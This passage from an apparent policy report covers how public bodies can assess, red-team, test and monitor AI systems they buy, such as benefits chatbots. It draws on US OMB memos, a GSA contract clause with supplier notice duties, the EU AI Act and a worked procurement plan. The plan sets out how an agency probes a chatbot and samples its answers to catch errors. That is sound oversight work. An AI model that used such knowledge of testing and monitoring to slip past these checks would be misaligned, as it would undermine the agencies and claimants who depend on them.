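| Executive directive | Any of the four, from departments that answer to the office issuing it | That office, such as the Treasury Board in Canada or OMB in the US |
| Purchasing contract | Information, access and repairs, from the supplier | The public body that signed it |
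| Budget condition | Whatever the funder demands in return for the money | The finance ministry, legislature or department that pays |
| Audit | Records, interviews and usually a public reply | An audit office or inspector general |

Statutes can give the person harmed a right to sue, which M-25-21 does not. But they are slow to write, and courts may take years to settle what their general terms mean. South Wales Police began scanning faces in 2017, and it was 2020 before a court ruled that the force had not done enough to meet the equality duty.

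Officials can write a directive much faster than legislators can pass a law, but the next government can replace it just as fast. M-25-21, the second US memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI, replaced the first after just over a year. A directive also binds only the government that issues it. Even if M-25-21 had existed in 2013, it would not have bound Michigan's unemployment agency, because the agency is run by the state.

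Budget conditions already applied to that agency, because federal grants help pay for running state unemployment insurance. The Social Security Act makes those grants depend on administrative methods that can reasonably be expected to pay people in full and on time, and on a fair hearing for anyone whose claim the state denies. MiDAS ran for about two years under those conditions, which were too general to specify what to test. A funder could instead refuse to pay for fraud software until the state has published the error rate from a silent run. It would be wise to withhold only the software money, since cutting an unemployment office's whole grant would delay payments to claimants, and the state would probably expect the funder to back down.

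Auditors can see records that journalists cannot, but they rarely have the power to order a change. They also need a standard to audit against. The inspectors at the Internal Revenue Service could report missing impact assessments because M-25-21 already required them.

Contracts bind the supplier, and the other routes depend on them. An agency that must assess a system cannot do so if the supplier is free to withhold the facts, so it needs a purchase contract that includes the right to assess the software.

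### Buying the right to test

OMB's director issued M-25-21 and its companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, on the same day. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers a purchase from the first meeting to the end of the contract. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older ones when agencies renew them.

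Before seeking bids, the agency assembles a team from different specialisms, lists the likely risks and makes an initial judgment about whether the use will be high-impact. If it probably will be, the agency tells bidders so, where practicable, and explains which documents they must provide. The memorandum suggests requiring suppliers to give enough information to complete the impact assessment. This would help with a weakness in Canada's questionnaire, which could give a project a lower risk score because its supplier hadn't provided information about its training data. Under M-25-22, a supplier that didn't provide this information could lose the contract.

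Agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let them continue testing afterwards, for example every three or six months. These later tests use the agency's own data, which should resemble real cases as closely as possible and be hidden from the supplier. An agency may let the supplier run the tests, but must then, if practicable, demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

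The memorandum encourages but does not require some equally important terms. These include a performance standard that each new version must meet before it goes live, and a return to the old version if the new one falls short. The memorandum also advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, and to make sure they can move their data elsewhere. San Diego's cameras stayed up after the council voted against them, which shows what can happen when a public body has no way to stop using a system.

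Claimants get little directly from any of this. Vought says contracts must not stop an agency from sharing the supplier's test results internally, so the public has to rely on whatever the agency negotiates or chooses to publish. The memorandum also excludes common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. A word processor that an office uses mainly for its AI functions would probably be covered, but somebody has to notice that staff are using it this way.

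### The General Services Administration's clause

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, turned some of these ideas into standard contract language. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have applied to contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" of every kind. After two rounds of comments, the final version of 28 September covers only large language models and similar systems. It applies if the language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into or comes out of it (The Legal 500, *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

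The clause therefore covers a chatbot for claimants. It would not cover a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which added up 15 inputs to produce a risk score, or the disability tool that sorts claims. M-25-22 covers both, but under it the agency has to write its own terms. The clause was narrowed in response to reasonable complaints from industry about contractors who use AI only incidentally, but this left the older kind of system, which did the damage in the Netherlands, without a standard clause.

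The clause has been compulsory in new GSA solicitations since 19 October 2026. Contracting officers may choose to add it to existing contracts, but only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the supplier gets something in return, according to Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking. As of mid-November, that rulemaking was still to come.

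Much of the clause protects data. Suppliers may not train models for other customers on government data, for instance, without permission. For an agency that wants to know whether its chatbot still works, the duties to give notice are more useful:

| What happens | When the supplier must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| The supplier is going to add or replace a model | 30 days beforehand |
| The model's developer announces that it will retire the model | Within 5 business days of the announcement |
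| A change makes answers more biased or less truthful, or weakens safeguards | Within 7 days |
| The supplier materially breaches the clause | Within 72 hours of knowing |
| A security incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovering it, then daily updates |

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the seven-day rule, and The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) gives the other deadlines. Seven days is a long time for a busy service, because a chatbot that handles 100,000 questions a year would answer nearly 2,000 before the agency heard that its answers had become worse. The 30-day notice is better because the agency can test the new model before any claimant uses it.

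GSA's AI contract clause also lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend the model at any time. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That should help where the terms forbid customers from attacking a product, at least for automated assessments. An agency that wants manual red-teaming would be safer to say so in the contract.

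Suppliers must provide "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight for AI agents, and the agency must have access to a summary of the steps the system records. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It would show, for example, that an agent opened a claimant's file and changed an address, which is most of what an investigator needs.

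### Objections to the clause

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft's "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. GSA then eased the rules on foreign control for fully open models, but not for open-weight models, which an agency might choose in order to protect claimants' data.

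Suppliers that build on somebody else's model have a stronger complaint, since they are answerable for changes they do not control. A small firm selling benefits chatbots that run on a large developer's model would owe the agency 30 days' notice of a new model, but the developer might give the firm only two weeks. Small suppliers often cannot bargain for better terms as large ones can, so the duty may reduce the number of bidders. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the final version could still make it harder for companies to sell to government. Even so, somebody has to warn the agency, and the supplier is better placed to learn of changes than an agency that has no contract with the developer.

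Civil liberties groups worry about how officials will use the right to test. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's final text omits most of that language but still lets the government assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who wants the government to test for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the wording to coerce a supplier, though he considers the final text much less open to political abuse than the drafts.

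This also matters in practice for benefits offices, because a supplier that can lose its contract over an undefined test has reason to put more effort into pleasing officials and less into getting deadlines right. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June draft would let the government run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks in advance. Secret questions are good practice for benefit rates, where the supplier can check the marking against the regulations afterwards, but there is no such standard for "ideological content".

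Defense Department contract language gives a supplier 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output seems to break the unbiased AI principles, and treats compliance as a material term of the contract, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Other agencies could use the same procedure for ordinary mistakes. A benefits agency, for example, could apply it to wrong advice, with a shorter deadline.

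### What developers must do anyway

Some duties fall on the developer whoever the customer is, so an agency does not have to test everything itself. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (the Act's term for red-teaming), and to document the results. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers a year later.

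These tests concern "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so they will not reveal that a chatbot confuses two disability benefits. The developer must give the documents to the AI Office on request but has no duty to show them to a council. Article 53 is more useful to a public body that builds its own chatbot on one of these models, because it requires developers to give those who build on a model enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do.

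Under an Illinois law, independent audits of AI developers will start in 2028. An agency that signs a three-year contract now could require its supplier to hand over the audit reports once they exist.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. A promise like this becomes more useful when a customer copies it into a contract. A company that has publicly agreed to have an external auditor will find it awkward to refuse an agency a summary of the auditor's findings.

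### Whether agencies have the staff

At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the staff and contractors to do it. He wants AI agents to do the work and report back, but only if they have minimal privileges and run on well-protected networks that the department monitors constantly (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and wants to keep humans in the loop.

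Rojas works on security, where nobody could read every event on a network, so his view should not apply unchanged to decisions about people. But it is reasonable for some public services. If staff spent two minutes checking each of a chatbot's 100,000 answers a year, they would need about 3,300 hours, or two full-time people. Checking a random 5% would take about 170 hours. If the chatbot were wrong 1% of the time, that sample would put the error rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%, which is precise enough to decide whether to keep the chatbot.

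Checking the sample would correct only about 50 of the 1,000 wrong answers, however, and the other 950 would reach claimants. Sampling is a reasonable way to monitor advice that a claimant can check with an officer, but it is a poor safeguard for decisions to stop somebody's payments, where each mistake can leave a family unable to pay its rent. An agency should not automate those decisions unless it can afford to have a person check them.

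Lack of knowledge may be as big an obstacle as lack of time. In 2025 the Auditor-General of New South Wales found 357 AI tools in use at 21 of the 26 large state agencies it reviewed, according to a legal article on Mondaq. Agencies' difficulties included applying governance frameworks, managing sensitive data and overcoming staff's limited understanding of AI. The agencies that used AI had an average of 17 tools each. Even if only one in ten tools needed a full impact assessment, or fewer than two per agency, someone would have to understand all 17 well enough to identify them, including AI features added to software the agency already had.

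### The four practices compared

The costs below are rough judgments, and they assume a system of moderate size.

| | Impact assessment | Red-teaming | Real-world testing | Public participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can carry it out | The public body, with an outside reviewer | Its own staff for wrong advice, specialists for attacks on the model | The public body, with help from a statistician | The public body or an independent organiser |
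| Access needed | The supplier's documents | A copy of the system and permission to attack it | Real cases and a log of the system's outputs | Plans that officials can still change |
| Cost and staff | Weeks of staff time | Days to weeks | Often the highest, since staff re-examine many cases | Low for interviews, high for an assembly |
| Best legal route | Statute or directive | Contract, plus statute for developers | Statute or directive, with a contract for access | Statute or local ordinance |
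| Strength of evidence | Fair that it produces useful records, weak that it stops bad systems | Strong that it finds flaws, weak on how common they are | Strong on how often a system errs, if the test is large enough | Fair that it changes the rules of use, weak that it stops systems |
| Adaptation for a small body | A standard form for each product, plus a page on local conditions | Testers whom several councils share | A joint pilot | A joint panel of claimants |

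Sharing helps most with real-world testing. Six councils that each handled 500 claims during a pilot would together have the 3,000 or so needed to notice that a tool is wrong on 10% of a minority group's claims and 5% of everyone else's. They would have to use the same version and threshold to avoid averaging the results of different systems.

A council can fill in a standard form by copying its neighbour's answers, without thinking about its own claimants. The local page is meant to prevent this, so it should require facts the neighbour cannot know, such as how many of the council's own addresses on file are out of date and how long its appeals take.

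Governments already share purchasing. In October GSA extended a price agreement for Anthropic's Claude models that gives federal, state, local and tribal bodies a 40% discount with no minimum order, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). At that price, testing the software may well cost more than buying it, so an agreement like this could also include shared testing, with one red-team report for each new version that every buyer could read.

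### A benefits agency buys a chatbot

Suppose a federal agency that pays a disability benefit wants a chatbot to answer about 100,000 questions a year. The hours in this plan are invented, but they show where the effort goes:

| Month | What the agency does | Practice | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interviews ten former claimants and drafts the assessment | Participation, impact assessment | 80 |
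| 2–3 | Tells bidders what documents it needs, and writes 400 test questions | Preparation | 120 |
| 4 | Marks three bidders' answers to the 400 questions | Testing before purchase | 60 |
| 5 | Negotiates and signs the contract | Purchasing | 40 |
| 6 | Attacks the chatbot on a copy with invented records, then repeats the attacks after repairs | Red-teaming | 150 |
| 7 | Compares the chatbot's answers with officers' answers to 1,000 real questions | Real-world testing (silent run) | 85 |
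| 8 | Finishes the assessment and gets a reviewer's comments, and an official accepts the risk or refuses | Impact assessment | 60 |
| 9–11 | Opens the chatbot in one region and checks 100 answers a week | Real-world testing (pilot) | 65 |
| 12–14 | Opens it everywhere and checks 100 answers a week | Monitoring | 65 |
| 15 | Holds the first review, with claimants | All four | 75 |
| **Total** | | | **800** |

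The agency applies the safeguards for high-impact AI to the chatbot because the former claimants it interviews describe losing money by missing a deadline. It could argue that the chatbot is not high-impact, since it only gives information and so is not a principal basis for any decision.

The three bidders' products get 8, 16 and 30 of the 400 questions wrong. The third is clearly worse than the first, and the agency drops it. The gap between the first two could be due to chance, since two equally good products would differ by that much about one time in ten. The second bidder agrees to restore the old version if a new one fails the agency's tests, and to let the agency publish a summary of the red-teaming. The first refuses both. The agency chooses the second, betting that its errors can be reduced later.

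Red-teaming finds that the chatbot gives the wrong deadline to claimants who mention a hospital stay. The error comes from an old leaflet among the documents the agency supplied, so no test by the developer would have caught it. During the silent run, the chatbot does badly when people mix up two benefits, so the agency arranges for it to pass those questions to an officer.

The agency decided at the start not to open the chatbot to the public if more than 0.5% of its answers gave a wrong deadline. A silent run of 1,000 questions with no wrong deadlines suggests the true error rate is below about 0.3%. If eight answers had given a wrong deadline, the official would have had to refuse to open the chatbot or explain in writing why the limit no longer mattered.

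In month 13 the supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model. Staff rerun the 400 questions and all the attacks that once worked. The new model does better on the questions but makes the hospital mistake again, so the agency keeps the old version while the supplier repairs the new one. It can do this only because it negotiated the right to, and only while the old model exists. If the developer retires that model, the supplier must make best efforts to provide its successor, which has the fault. The agency therefore needs enough officers to take over answering questions for a few weeks.

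At the first review, the agency looks at the sampled answers, complaints and appeals, and asks a panel of claimants about problems the figures don't show. It can then keep the chatbot, change it or end the contract. Before ending the contract, it should export the conversations. The GSA clause requires suppliers to delete government data when the contract ends unless the contracting officer directs otherwise, and a claimant who appeals a year later may need to prove what the chatbot said.

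If an officer needs ten minutes to answer a question, 100,000 questions a year take nearly 17,000 hours. The 800 hours of checking are about 5% of the work the chatbot is meant to take over. A council with 5,000 questions a year would spend roughly as long on these checks as its staff now spend answering claimants. If ten such councils shared the question-writing, the bids and the red-teaming, each would still spend about 500 hours, though it could reduce this by checking fewer answers. Many of them would do better to hire another person to answer the telephone.
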